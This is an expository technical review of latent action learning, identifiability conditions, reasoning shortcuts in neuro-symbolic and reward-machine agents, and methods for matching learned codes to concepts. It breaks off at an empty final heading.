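Reversing the line swaps "open" and "shut" but preserves all transitions, so two matchings between the graph and the map remain. If the door can't be shut once opened, only one matching remains, even if the actions have no names. An irreversible event can therefore show which state on the map a code represents, provided that the map and the graph contain the same states. If the graph has separate states for different wall colours and the map doesn't, their states no longer match one-to-one.

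### Latent actions

The algorithms for hidden states use recorded actions, but most videos don't include any. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act Without Actions*, infer a code for the missing action from the observations before and after it. Their method, latent action policies (LAPO), has three stages:

1. An inverse model receives two successive observations, *x* and *x′*, and outputs a latent action *â*. A forward model receives *x* and *â* and predicts *x′*. Training both to minimize the prediction error forces *â* to carry what the forward model can't work out from *x*. Vector quantisation limits how much information *â* can carry.
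2. The inverse model labels the videos with latent actions, and a policy learns to imitate them.
3. A small set of recordings with known actions, or practice in the real environment, teaches a decoder to turn latent actions into real ones.

In *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, Lachapelle (2025) notes that Genie, a 2024 model that generates interactive environments, applied this idea on a larger scale.

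Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, using about 8 million frames of expert play. After 4 million frames of practice, the fine-tuned policies matched the experts on average, while ordinary RL from scratch reached 44% of expert performance. Without any practice, a decoder trained on fewer than 256 labelled transitions matched the same RL baseline. The latent actions as a whole therefore contain much of the information about the real ones.

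Individual latent actions were less clearly structured. In seven games, including Maze and Miner, the inverse model's outputs formed clear clusters that matched the real actions. In five others, including CoinRun and Ninja, they were more fragmented. These games show only part of the level, so moving reveals new scenery, and *â* must also describe that scenery for the forward model to predict it. In BigFish, each real action had four clusters, which is a case of splitting. Schmidt and Jiang suggest this happens because the same action has different effects in different parts of the game.

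### One code for left and right

Because both models receive the current observation, a latent action can mean different things in different situations. In Lachapelle's example, an agent can move left or right. In situation $x_0$, code 1 stands for "left" and code 2 for "right". In situation $x_1$, the codes are swapped. The forward model's input identifies the situation, so its predictions are just as good as with consistent codes.

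With two actions and ten clearly different situations, the inverse model can assign code 1 to either action separately in each situation. That gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ encodings with the same prediction error, but only two are consistent, meaning that each code stands for the same action in every situation. In general, *k* actions and *n* situations allow $(k!)^n$ encodings with *k* codes, of which *k*! are consistent.

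Inconsistency matters when the codes are examined without the observations. If "left" and "right" are equally common and each convention applies in half the situations, code 1 stands for "left" half the time. By itself, the code then appears unrelated to the action, although the code and the observation together determine it. A decoder therefore can't recover the action from the code alone, however many labelled examples it has. It can if it also receives the observation, but Lachapelle expects it to need more labelled examples.

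Schmidt and Jiang found signs of this problem. As they added labelled transitions, the decoder that used only latent actions stopped improving before it matched decoders trained through practice. They think this is probably because latent actions depend on the state. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, though, because practice also improved the policy by training it on rewards.

They added vector quantisation partly to counter this dependence, arguing that a limited set of codes has to be reused across situations. Removing it lowered performance and made the latent actions more fragmented. But the count above uses only two codes, the minimum for two actions, so reusing codes doesn't guarantee that they keep the same meaning. Any tendency towards consistency has to come from what the networks learn easily.

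The same freedom applies to the observation codes in a Dreamer-style agent, where the memory $h_t$ is the context. The encoder can in principle rename the codes differently for each distinguishable memory, as long as the decoder and the other networks account for the same renaming.

### When latent actions have a fixed meaning

Lachapelle asks when training rules out such encodings. The analysis assumes that an expert in situation *x* chooses one of *k* actions, possibly at random, and that the next observation is $x' = g(x,a)$ with no other source of randomness. A good latent action should meet three requirements, or desiderata:

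- **Determinism:** in a given situation, a given action always receives the same code.
- **Disentanglement:** the code depends only on the action and not on the situation.
- **Informativeness:** different actions receive different codes.

Training can fail in two basic ways. If nothing limits the latent action, it can be a copy of the next observation. The forward model then predicts perfectly by outputting that copy, but the code has not isolated the action. If the expert always does the same thing in a given situation, the forward model may be able to predict the next observation from the current one alone. The latent action is then unnecessary, so the inverse model can output the same code every time.

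The theorem concerns a modified LAPO objective, in which the inverse model outputs a probability $\hat q(\hat a\mid x,x')$ for each code:

$$\min_{\hat g,\hat q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat a\sim \hat q}\,\|x'-\hat g(x,\hat a)\|^2+\beta\, H\big(\hat q(\cdot\mid x,x')\big)\Big].$$

The entropy *H* is zero only when the inverse model is certain of its code. The number of codes must be finite and at least *k*, and both models must respond continuously to changes in the observations. Four assumptions about the data then secure the desiderata one after another:

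| Assumption | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A small change in the situation changes an action's result only slightly | Determinism, together with distinct effects |
| Distinct effects | In every situation, different actions lead to different next observations | Determinism, together with continuity |
| Connected support | The situations in which the expert may take a given action form one connected region | Disentanglement |
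| Overlapping support | For any two actions, there is a situation in which the expert might take either | Informativeness |

Continuity and distinct effects make a loss of zero possible, so for a fixed action, every optimal inverse model must give code 1 a probability of either 0 or 1. A continuous function can't jump from 0 to 1 within a connected region, so the code keeps the same meaning throughout. If "left" and "right" had the same code, the forward model would predict the same next observation for both in a situation where the expert might take either. But the two actions have different results, so the loss couldn't be zero.

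The assumptions are demanding. An agent facing a wall in a corridor may get the same result from several actions, which violates the assumption that actions have distinct effects. If a game has separate levels with no gradual transition between them, a code could change its meaning from one level to the next. In a grid world with finitely many possible pictures, every picture is an isolated point, so continuity doesn't restrict the codes.

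Under all four assumptions, each action has exactly one code, and any surplus codes go unused. The four clusters per action in BigFish don't match this result, so at least one assumption probably fails there. The training method may be the reason. Lachapelle conjectures that the vector-quantised version of LAPO can, in principle, learn codes whose meaning jumps suddenly, because it selects a single codebook entry and that choice can't vary continuously. The paper leaves this question to future work, so it is not known how often such jumps occur in practice.

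*World Action Verifier* applies the same conditions to transitions in only some of the state variables. The action can then be recovered up to a fixed relabelling, which is a permutation if there are as many codes as actions.

### When other things move

Lachapelle's theorem excludes changes that the agent doesn't cause, but real videos contain many. Suppose the agent's move changes 40 pixels by one unit, and a passer-by who walks left or right at random changes 400 others. Each has two equally likely directions. A two-code model has an average squared error of 100 if it records the agent's move and 10 if it records the passer-by's, so training favours a "latent action" that carries no information about the agent. With four codes the model can record both movements, but each real action then has two codes.

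This kind of failure has occurred in experiments. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) tested LAPO on simulated control tasks with distracting changes correlated with the actions. LAPO did poorly at learning useful latent actions, and simpler methods that used only the available action labels worked better. Using a small number of true action labels while learning the latent actions improved results significantly.

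*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) found that, on the same suite of tasks, moving backgrounds reduced LAPO's performance by a factor of 2.7, and adding changes in camera position and colour raised this factor to 4.4. A variant that first divides the picture into objects had a relative improvement over LAPO of 50% with moving backgrounds and 52% with all the distractions. The improvement from a variant based on masks fell from 50% to 26%. The paper attributes this difference to the first variant's pretrained image encoder, which is less sensitive to changes in appearance, so separating objects may not account for all of the benefit.

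*Segment to Focus* (2026) models the problem as an extended block MDP, whose hidden state has one part that the agent influences and another that changes by itself. A latent action should capture only changes in the part the agent influences. The paper's goal is to learn such latent actions without action labels in the first stage of training.

Knowing the actions still doesn't determine the codes for the state. *CausalWAM* (2026) points out that, for robots that learn from demonstrations, two models can fit the same observations and actions even though their latent variables are mixed differently. A flexible network could base the robot's actions on variables that also contain information about a tablecloth that had no effect on the demonstrator's movements. Labels still help with latent actions because they show which action the demonstrator took, but they don't show which features of the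 scene led to it.

### Comparing demonstrators

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) uses a different source of information, the differences between demonstrators. By analogy, a video of a television changing channels doesn't show whether the television is faulty or someone is using a remote control. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, a fault is the more likely explanation. If the rate depends on who is watching, and viewers can affect the screen only through their actions, then the viewers' actions must be affecting the channel.

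Formally, demonstrator *e* takes action *a* in situation *o* with probability $\pi_e(a\mid o)$, and all demonstrators share the same environment:

$$p(o'\mid o,e)=\sum_{a=1}^{k}p(o'\mid o,a)\,\pi_e(a\mid o).$$

With one demonstrator, many combinations of actions and policies fit the observed transitions. If two outcomes are equally likely, the demonstrator may be choosing equally often between two actions that each guarantee a different outcome. Or one of two equally common actions may lead to the first outcome 75% of the time, and the other action may lead to it 25% of the time.

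Schur proves that the actions' effects and every demonstrator's policy are identifiable up to relabelling if the demonstrators differ enough. The proof assumes that the number of actions is known, that there are at least as many demonstrators as actions, and that no action's effect is a weighted sum of the others'. The method selects the explanation whose action effects are least spread out among all those that fit.

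The demonstrators must differ considerably. Suppose pressing a button always changes the channel, but viewers press it at different rates, so the channel changes 20% of the time with one viewer and 60% with another. The method would instead infer two actions that change the channel 20% and 60% of the time, because their effects are closer together than those of the true actions. With two actions, Schur's diversity condition excludes this case by requiring, in every situation, one demonstrator who always takes the first action and one who always takes the second. With three actions, no demonstrator has to stick to a single action, but for each action there must be one who never takes it in that situation.

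The theorem first applies to each situation separately, so the codes could still change meaning between situations. As in Lachapelle's result, continuity and a connected space of observations prevent this if different actions have different effects everywhere. The codes are then known up to a single permutation, which a few labelled actions can resolve. If the space has several disconnected parts, each part has its own permutation and needs its own labels. Schur derives a practical training loss from the theory but reports no experiments with it.

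## Can reward or a known task fix what a symbol means?

We can't tell from transitions alone which code belongs to which room in a symmetrical ring, so someone has to supply a few labels. Written rules might replace these labels. If an agent knows that it earns a reward for reaching "the pickaxe", the symbol already has a name, and the agent only has to learn which pictures it applies to. But many wrong matches between symbols and pictures can satisfy the same rules.

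### Right answers from wrong concepts

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a neural network with logical rules. The network, called the concept extractor, assigns values to a list of named concepts, and fixed rules derive a label from those values. The training data usually include the correct label but not the concept values, because annotating every concept in every picture is expensive.

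*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its extractor detects pedestrians and red lights, and the car's rule is to stop if either is present. Suppose the extractor classifies every pedestrian as a red light and vice versa. The car still stops whenever it should, so the training loss is as low as with the correct concepts. This is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong grounding of concepts that still yields every correct label. More data won't remove it, even if the images show every combination of pedestrians and lights.

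The error matters when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine putting the same extractor into an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. Because the extractor swaps the two concepts, the ambulance would stop at red lights and drive on when pedestrians are on the road.

It is hard to know how common such shortcuts are in real applications, but Marconato and colleagues list many studies in which predictors trained in the standard way learned them.

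### Counting the wrong maps

We can describe a shortcut without referring to pictures. Let *g* be the list of true concept values in a picture, α(*g*) the list that the extractor reports, and β the rule that turns a list into a label. If the picture determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, the number of maps α that fit the training data perfectly is

$$N=\sum_{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}.$$

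The correct map, which reports every list as it is, is one of them. The other *N* − 1 are shortcuts.

If every combination of values occurs in training, we can calculate *N* by hand. A perfect extractor may output any list that leads to the right label, so *M* lists with the same label contribute a factor of $M^M$. In the car example, only "no pedestrian, no red light" has the label "go", and the other three lists have the label "stop". That gives $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$ maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. Some shortcuts swap the two concepts, and others give the same list for every scene in which the car has to stop.

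An extractor can also divide its probability among several lists. For predictors that use probabilistic logic, every perfect solution of this kind is a mixture of the maps counted here. So if the correct map is the only one that fits, dividing the probability can't introduce shortcuts.

### What reconstruction adds

A world model's codes must also reconstruct the picture, which rules out some shortcuts. To count them, take the toy world with three facts: the agent holds the key, the door is open, and the light is on. Let the label be their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are true and 0 otherwise.

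Four of the eight states have an odd number of true facts, and four have an even number. The label alone therefore allows $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ maps. In the most extreme ones, the extractor uses one list for all odd states and another for all even ones, so the lists preserve only the parity.

Perfect reconstruction requires a different list for each state. This rules out every extractor map that merges states, which is more than 99% of the maps, and leaves the $4! \times 4! = 576$ that permute the four odd states among themselves and the four even states among themselves.

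Only 24 of the 576 maps reorder the three facts, swap 0 and 1 in an even number of them, or do both. In the other 552, at least one coordinate depends on more than one fact. In one of these, the extractor swaps "nothing is true" with "key held, door open, light off" and reports the other six states correctly, so the coordinate for the key is right in six states and wrong in two.

Reconstruction alone allows all 8! = 40,320 one-to-one codings. The parity label reduces that number by a factor of 70, but it can't distinguish states that have the same parity.

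The architecture can help more. Suppose the three facts are three identical lamps, each lit or unlit, and one network examines them one at a time, so any error it makes on one lamp applies to all of them. If it reports lit lamps as unlit and unlit lamps as lit, an even number of lit lamps becomes odd, and the label is wrong. Reporting the same value for every lamp also fails, so only the correct map remains. With two lamps, reversing both leaves the parity unchanged, so that shortcut remains. Marconato and colleagues give this two-bit example, where processing the bits separately reduces the number of maps from 16 to 2.

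Both remedies are harder to apply to real scenes. Examining objects one at a time requires a method for finding them, and reconstructing a street scene may require object boundaries that the raw pixels don't supply.

### An agent that knows its task but not its symbols

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) brings the same problem into reinforcement learning. It places an agent in a grid inspired by Minecraft, with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. One of the tasks is to visit three of these items at least once, in any order. I will use the pickaxe, the lava and the door for the example.

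The agent receives this task as an automaton, a table of states and transitions. The automaton has eight states, one for each set of items that the agent may already have visited. Its five input symbols are "pickaxe", "gem", "door", "lava" and "empty cell". The agent isn't told what any of these symbols looks like. It observes either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 pixel image, and neither shows which items it visited earlier.

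The missing part is the grounder, a network that turns each observation into probabilities for the five symbols. Training works as follows:

1. The agent plays several episodes and records its observations and rewards.
2. The grounder assigns symbol probabilities to each observation.
3. The automaton turns these into probabilities for its own states, and then for the rewards.
4. Training adjusts the grounder until the predicted rewards match the recorded ones.

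If $p_t(i)$ is the probability of symbol *i* at time *t*, the third step is

$$q_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\,q_{t-1}M_i,\qquad r_t=q_tR,$$

where $q_t$ lists the probabilities of the automaton's states, $M_i$ contains the transitions for symbol *i*, and *R* assigns a reward to each state. The policy receives the observation together with $q_t$, which serves as its memory of the task.

If the reward came only at the end, failed episodes would give the grounder no feedback, and a successful one would show only that the last observation was a pickaxe, a door or lava. Umili and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how many steps of the task remain, which gives four reward levels for three items.

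In the experiments, this agent generally earned much more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent memory. It came close to agents that had the true grounding from the start, especially when it observed coordinates. But the comparison measures only reward, so it doesn't test whether the symbols had their intended meanings.

### Shortcuts that no data can remove

Of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ maps from the five true symbols to reported ones, 24 leave every reward unchanged, including the correct map. The pickaxe, the lava and the door each bring the agent one step closer to its goal the first time it visits them. The grounder must therefore give each a different one of these three names, which it can do in 3! = 6 ways. The gem and the empty cell never change the reward, so each can be called "gem" or "empty cell", which gives 2 × 2 = 4 ways and 6 × 4 = 24 maps in total.

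Umili and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds such maps for any task automaton. There are infinitely many sequences of symbols, so the algorithm tests them in order of length. It starts with all 3,125 maps and the sequences of length one, discards any map that changes a reward, then lengthens the sequences by one symbol and repeats the test. It stops lengthening a sequence once the original and renamed versions have both reached states they can't leave, and it skips symbols that don't change the state of either version. The surviving maps are the correct one and the shortcuts that no amount of data can remove.

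The same reasoning about the roles of symbols reproduces the counts for all eight tasks in the paper, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are different items:

| Task | Maps that leave every reward unchanged |
|---|---|
| Visit *a* and *b* in any order | 2! × 3³ = 54 |
| Visit *a*, *b* and *c* in any order | 3! × 2² = 24 |
| Visit *a*, then *b* | 3³ = 27 |
| Visit *a*, then *b*, and *c* at any time | 2² = 4 |
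| Visit *a* and *b*, never *c* | 2! × 2² = 8 |
| Visit *a* and *b*, never *c* or *d* | 2! × 2² = 8 |
| Visit *a*, then *b*, never *c* | 2² = 4 |
| Visit *a*, then *b*, never *c* or *d* | 2² = 4 |

The average is 27.3 for the four tasks without forbidden items and 6 for the four with them. The algorithm took 0.6 and 0.2 seconds on average, while checking every map took about 435 and 400 seconds.

### Is 27 a low number?

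Umili and colleagues call these counts "relatively low" and conclude that the tasks are suitable for learning symbols. Marconato and colleagues, including Umili, write in an overview that the same algorithm revealed an "extremely high number" of shortcuts in common tasks.

The two descriptions differ because one compares the remaining maps with all possible maps, and the other compares them with the single correct one. An average of 27.3 is less than 1% of the 3,125 possible maps, so the rewards rule out nearly all of them. But if training were equally likely to end with any of the 24 maps for the three-item task, it would find the correct one in about 4% of runs.

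Larger vocabularies make the contrast sharper. With *n* symbols and a task of visiting *k* items in any order, $k!\,(n-k)^{n-k}$ maps remain. For ten symbols and three items, that is 4,941,258 maps, but only 0.05% of all possible ones. "Extremely high" would suit this count, but it is an odd description of the published counts, none of which exceeds 54.

The counts also assume that the agent's data contain every possible sequence. If the agent never steps on the gem, the rewards don't restrict how the grounder labels it, and 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 maps fit instead of 24. This can easily happen because an agent that has learned the task has no reason to visit the gem.

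The counts include only maps that give every observation of a symbol the same label. A real grounder can label one empty cell "gem" and another "empty cell" without changing any predicted reward. With 20 empty cells, there are more than a million ways to assign these two labels.

### Why swapped symbols fail on a new task

Suppose the grounder has swapped the symbols for the pickaxe and the lava. When the agent steps on the lava, its automaton records a visit to the pickaxe. The number of remaining items is still correct, and the policy has learned to act on the swapped record, so the agent performs as well as it would with correct symbols.

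Now we reuse the grounder for a new task, in which the agent must reach the pickaxe without touching the lava. The automaton registers success when the agent steps on the lava and failure when it reaches the pickaxe, so a policy that follows the automaton will walk into the lava.

Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts don't hurt performance on a single task because they only rename symbols and never merge them. This is true of the symbols that matter for the task, but half of the 24 maps give the gem and the empty cell the same name. The grounder then can't tell the two apart, so renaming the symbols won't help if a later task requires the gem.

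### What a second task can remove

Training on several tasks at once rules out every map that fails on any of them. In the car example, adding the ambulance's rule would eliminate the swap. Marconato and colleagues prove in general that a map remains possible only if it gives the right label in every task.

Suppose the second task for the agent in the grid is to visit the pickaxe and the gem in any order. By itself, this task allows 54 maps. Together with the first, it leaves only two. The pickaxe is the only item that counts in both tasks, the gem counts only in the second, and the empty cell counts in neither, so all three have fixed names. The lava and the door still have the same role as each other in each task, so they can be swapped. A third task that involves the door but not the lava would leave only one map.

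A rule about order can also reduce the number of possible maps within one task. If the agent has to visit the pickaxe before the lava, and the door at any time, the number falls from 24 to 4. Only the gem and the empty cell remain ambiguous.

The choice of the second task matters. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits and just two training examples, a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2. If a network reads each digit separately and may give it any value from 0 to 9, the number of assignments that fit depends on the labels:

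| Labels for each pair | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

In these two examples, swapping 4 with 5 or 2 with 3 changes neither the sum nor the product, so the two tasks together don't leave only the correct assignment, contrary to the overview's claim. More varied data can solve the problem without a second task. For example, adding the sum of two 5s and the sum of a 5 and a 3 to the data determines all four digits.

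In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) applied multi-task training to Neural Reward Machines. They wrote the tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events. The agent learned a policy and a grounder together from many of these tasks, in a grid and in a continuous navigation environment. Its rewards were sparser than those in the earlier work: 1 for completing a task, −1 for making it impossible to complete, and 0 otherwise.

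Neural Reward Machines have difficulty learning a single task when rewards are sparse. Pannacci and colleagues report that training on many tasks together provided enough information to infer the symbols' correct grounding. Their agent performed about as well as one that knew the true symbols, including on formulas it had not seen in training. It also performed much better than the only earlier method for this setting.

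Success on new formulas is better evidence of correct symbols than success on one task, because a new formula can give the symbols different roles. But ambiguity may not have been the main obstacle. One example task is to visit an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava, in a grid that also contains an apple. All five items have different roles, so complete data would leave only the correct map. The task is hard because the agent receives a positive reward only after finishing the whole sequence. Training on many tasks may therefore help partly by making informative rewards more frequent.

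### When the rules are learned too

So far, the rules have been fixed. Many models learn them together with the concepts, which creates more ways to produce the correct labels from wrong concepts, wrong rules or both. Samuele Bortolotti and colleagues studied these joint reasoning shortcuts in 2025.

Marconato and colleagues describe a model that must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can code even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learn to subtract the second code from the first. This gives the right answer on all the training data, but −1 for the missing combination.

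The key-and-door world shows how much ambiguity a learned rule adds. Let the label be 1 when exactly one of the two facts is true, and let the code have two bits. The table gives the number of solutions that fit every label, where a solution is a code together with a rule:

| | Rule known | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|
| Any code | 16 | 168 |
| Code must keep all four states apart | 4 | 24 |

If the rule is known, only one solution is correct in each case, because the rule fixes the names of the bits. If the rule is learned and can take any form, all 24 two-bit codings that keep the four states apart fit the label equally well, so the label provides no information about which one is right. Eight of the 24 match the intended coding after harmless renaming.

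In agents such as Dreamer, the policy and reward predictor are flexible, learned networks. Reward can discourage the encoder from merging states that need different predictions or actions, but a flexible network can use a recombined code as well as the intended one.

Restricting the rule doesn't always help. Many concept-based models use a linear rule, which computes a weighted sum of the concepts. A linear rule can't determine from *a* and *b* whether exactly one of them is true, unless one bit of the code is already *a* XOR *b*. In this example, requiring a linear rule would exclude all eight intended codings and keep the 16 mixed ones.

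Concept labels are also less effective here. According to Marconato and colleagues, a model trained with them can learn accurate concepts but incorrect rules, and neither concept labels nor multi-task training removes all joint shortcuts.

### An automaton learned from rewards

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, removed the earlier method's need for a known automaton. Their model learns the grounder and the automaton's transitions and state rewards from experience. A temperature setting pushes the model's probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the learned automaton resembles an ordinary one. They gave the model the true number of symbols, five, and tried automata with 5 and 30 states.

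The agent generally earned higher rewards than agents with recurrent memory, most clearly in tasks with forbidden items. Dewidar and Umili suggest that breaking a prohibition gives immediate and unambiguous feedback. They also describe the method as far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning, because an automaton is finite and compact.

However, the paper reports only rewards and doesn't check what the learned symbols stand for. The experiments follow the earlier setup, which includes a task of visiting three items in any order. An exact automaton for that task needs 8 states, yet the rewards were nearly the same with 5 states as with 30. High rewards are therefore weak evidence that the automaton is correct, and even weaker evidence that its symbols match the items.

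The learned symbols are also numbered arbitrarily, as codebook entries are. Someone can match the symbols to items after training, as long as the model hasn't merged or mixed them.

### Symbols without an intended meaning

Some agents avoid shortcuts because their designers build in knowledge of the environment. In one game where the agent collects shapes, researchers divided the picture into 25 patches, one for each cell, and in one case used pretrained shape detectors. Marconato and colleagues note that these solutions are specific to that game.

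Other agents obtain discrete symbols by clustering or discretising the features of a neural network. Marconato and colleagues include work by Hafner and colleagues in this group and note that such symbols have no predefined meaning, which may make the agent's behaviour harder to interpret. The idea of a reasoning shortcut doesn't strictly apply here, because there are no intended symbols for the agent to learn. If one coordinate of such a code equals *a* XOR *b*, a mistake arises only when a person labels it "door open".

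## How can meaning be assigned to a code and checked?

Measuring a model's performance won't show whether someone has misnamed one of its codes. Anyone interpreting a code has to know which claims performance supports and find other evidence for the rest.

### A test for claims

Good performance is evidence for a claim about a code only if the claim is also true of every other code that scores equally well on the training signal. Otherwise, the model could have performed just as well with a code for which the claim is false.

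Suppose training guarantees that a two-bit code keeps the four states of the key-and-door world apart, and nothing more.

| Claim | After relabelling | After recombination |
|---|---|---|
| The code as a whole determines whether the door is open | Still true | Still true |
| Two pictures with the same code show the same state | Still true | Still true |
| One of the bits tracks the door | Still true | May be false |
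| Bit 2 means "door open" | May be false | May be false |

The claim "Code 17 means danger" also fails the test, because the numbering of the codes is arbitrary. It can still be true of one trained model, and labels or experiments on that model can support it.

Which claims about the code pass depends on what training allows. If the key is so small that leaving it out barely changes the loss, training also allows merging, and even the claim that "the code as a whole determines whether the agent has the key" fails. If the data and the model meet the conditions of a sparse-graph theorem, recombination is impossible, and the claim that "one of the bits tracks the door" passes.

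For tasks with known rules, a program can do part of this work before anyone trains a model. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2024 tool, *countrss*, that turns the task into a logical formula and estimates how many mappings from true to reported concepts always give correct labels. The tool assumes that the model processes separate objects separately, so it can miss mappings that mix them. A 2026 procedure by Takemura and colleagues checks whether the intended mapping is the only one that always gives correct labels.

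### Matching codes to labels

The usual way to name codes is to label some pictures and count how often each code occurs with each concept. Here are invented counts for 100 pictures and two codes:

| | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Code 2 | 30 | 0 |

Many-to-one matching gives each code the concept that occurs with it most often. Here it labels both codes "door shut", which is right for 70 pictures, the same number as ignoring the code and always answering "shut". One-to-one matching requires a different concept for each code. Naming code 1 "open" and code 2 "shut" is right for 60 pictures, and the reverse is right for 40.

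Starting with the largest count would lead to the worse of these two matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm reliably finds the better one. It first converts the counts into values to minimize, for example by subtracting each from 40, which gives 0 and 10 in the first row and 10 and 40 in the second. It then subtracts constants from whole rows and columns. Each subtraction lowers the total of every one-to-one matching by the same amount, so the best matching doesn't change. Subtracting 10 from the second row and then 10 from the second column leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 20 in the second. Matching code 1 with "open" and code 2 with "shut" now gives a total of 0, and no matching can have a lower total.

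*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) solves the same kind of matching problem in time that grows with the cube of the number of variables. For 512 codes, that is about 134 million steps, whereas trying all 512! matchings would be impossible.

Many-to-one matching makes large codebooks look more accurate than they are. Suppose 100 labelled pictures are equally likely to show an open or a shut door, and a program gives each picture one of 512 codes at random. Most of the codes used appear only once, so naming each code after its most common concept is right for about 96 of the 100 pictures, but on new pictures the same names would be right half the time.

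One-to-one matching has the opposite bias. If two codes cover only open doors and two others only shut ones, all equally often, then only two of the four codes get a name and the score is 50%, even though each code shows perfectly whether the door is open. A fairer procedure lets several codes share a name, but chooses the names on one set of labelled pictures and scores them on another. It also helps to compare the result with random codes, as van den Oord and colleagues did for their speech codes.

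### When does renaming work?

Some researchers let a model learn unlabelled concepts and name them afterwards. According to Marconato and colleagues, this works only if the model has recovered the true concepts up to reordering and a one-to-one relabelling of each concept's values. A coordinate that swaps the values for an open and a closed door can therefore still be named correctly. But if one code covers both "key" and "no key", no name for it can be right in both cases.

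Recombined codes are an intermediate case. Renaming single bits can't turn *a* XOR *b* into *b*, but in the toy world one can name the four whole codes instead. This quickly becomes impractical as codes get larger. DreamerV2's code has 32 variables with 32 values each, so there are 1,024 values to name if each variable has its own meaning, but 2^160 whole codes to name if the variables are mixed.

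One measure of merging, called concept collapse, is 1 − *p*/*m*, where *m* is the number of possible concept combinations and *p* is the number the model ever outputs. If a model outputs only two of the four states, its collapse is 0.5. Marconato and colleagues warn that a model that only swaps two concepts scores 0, the best possible value. A model that merges two states and splits a third also scores 0 if it uses all four codes.

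### How many labels does it take?

Suppose a codebook has 512 equally common codes, and an annotator labels occurrences at random until every code has appeared at least once. After *i* different codes have appeared, the next occurrence is a new one with probability (512 − *i*)/512, so the average wait is 512/(512 − *i*). Adding up these waits gives

$$512\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{512}\right)\approx 3{,}490$$

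labelled occurrences. The first half of the codes takes only about 354 of them, and the last code alone takes 512 on average. Unequal frequencies make it worse, since a code that makes up one in 100,000 occurrences takes 100,000 labels on average to find.

Running the encoder takes much less work than labelling, so the annotator can compute the codes of many unlabelled pictures and then label one picture per code. This reduces the number of labels needed to 512, but a single example can't show whether a code is consistent. Ten examples per code would require 5,120 labels, even with this selection.

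Naming would take far fewer labelled pictures if a code had separate coordinates with fixed meanings, because each picture would provide an example for every coordinate. If DreamerV2's 32 variables were independent and used their classes equally often, about 240 random pictures would show all 1,024 values at least once, though the annotator would have to record 32 facts about each picture.

Fokkema and colleagues study how many labels are needed to match learned variables to concepts when the encoder has already recovered the concepts, except for their order and a separate transformation of each. For every concept, they fit a regression on all the learned variables, with a penalty that pushes the influence of most variables to zero. They then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total influence. For a given accuracy and noise level, the sufficient number of labels grows logarithmically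 with the number of variables. The proof requires the learned variables to be almost uncorrelated (with correlations below about 0.07 in the simplest case), but the method also worked with stronger correlations in tests.

They tried it on simulated time series and on rendered images of 3D objects, using existing encoders. The table gives the share of concepts that the linear version matched to the wrong variable:

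| Data and encoder | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 3D objects, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the same time series, one encoder needed 20 labels and the other more than 1,000. A correct matching doesn't guarantee that the variables are accurate. With 10,000 labels, the iVAE's matching was perfect, but its matched variables explained only 28% of the variance in the concepts, compared with 77% for the DMS-VAE.

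Most of the variables in these tests were continuous. The logarithm is also taken of the number of variables, so it doesn't help with a single index that has 512 values, each of which needs its own name.

### A probe that finds nothing

Probes can miss information that a code contains. Suppose bit 1 is *a* and bit 2 is *a* XOR *b*, where *a* is the fact about the key and *b* is the fact about the door. If the two facts are independent and each is true half the time, a probe given only one bit can't predict *b* better than chance, although the two bits together determine it.

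A linear probe can't recover *b* even when given both bits, because its best fit is the constant ½, which gives an $R^2$ of zero. Adding the product of the bits as a third input lets the probe recover *b* exactly, since *b* = bit 1 + bit 2 − 2 × bit 1 × bit 2. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the code lacks the information.

A successful probe can also mislead. Reading bit 2 as "door shut" is right whenever the agent has the key and wrong whenever it doesn't. Since the agent has the key 80% of the time in the earlier example, the reading is right 80% of the time, and the bit could be mistaken for a slightly noisy door detector. Breaking down a probe's errors by the other known facts reveals this kind of mixing.

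What a linear probe can compute also depends on the code's format. If the code is a single index written as a one-hot vector, a linear probe can give each code its own output, so it can learn any function of the code. DreamerV2's code has 32 variables, and a linear probe on it adds up one lookup table per variable, so it can't compute an XOR of two variables. Testing every pair of variables would take 496 probes and would still miss an XOR of three.

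### Scores that mislead

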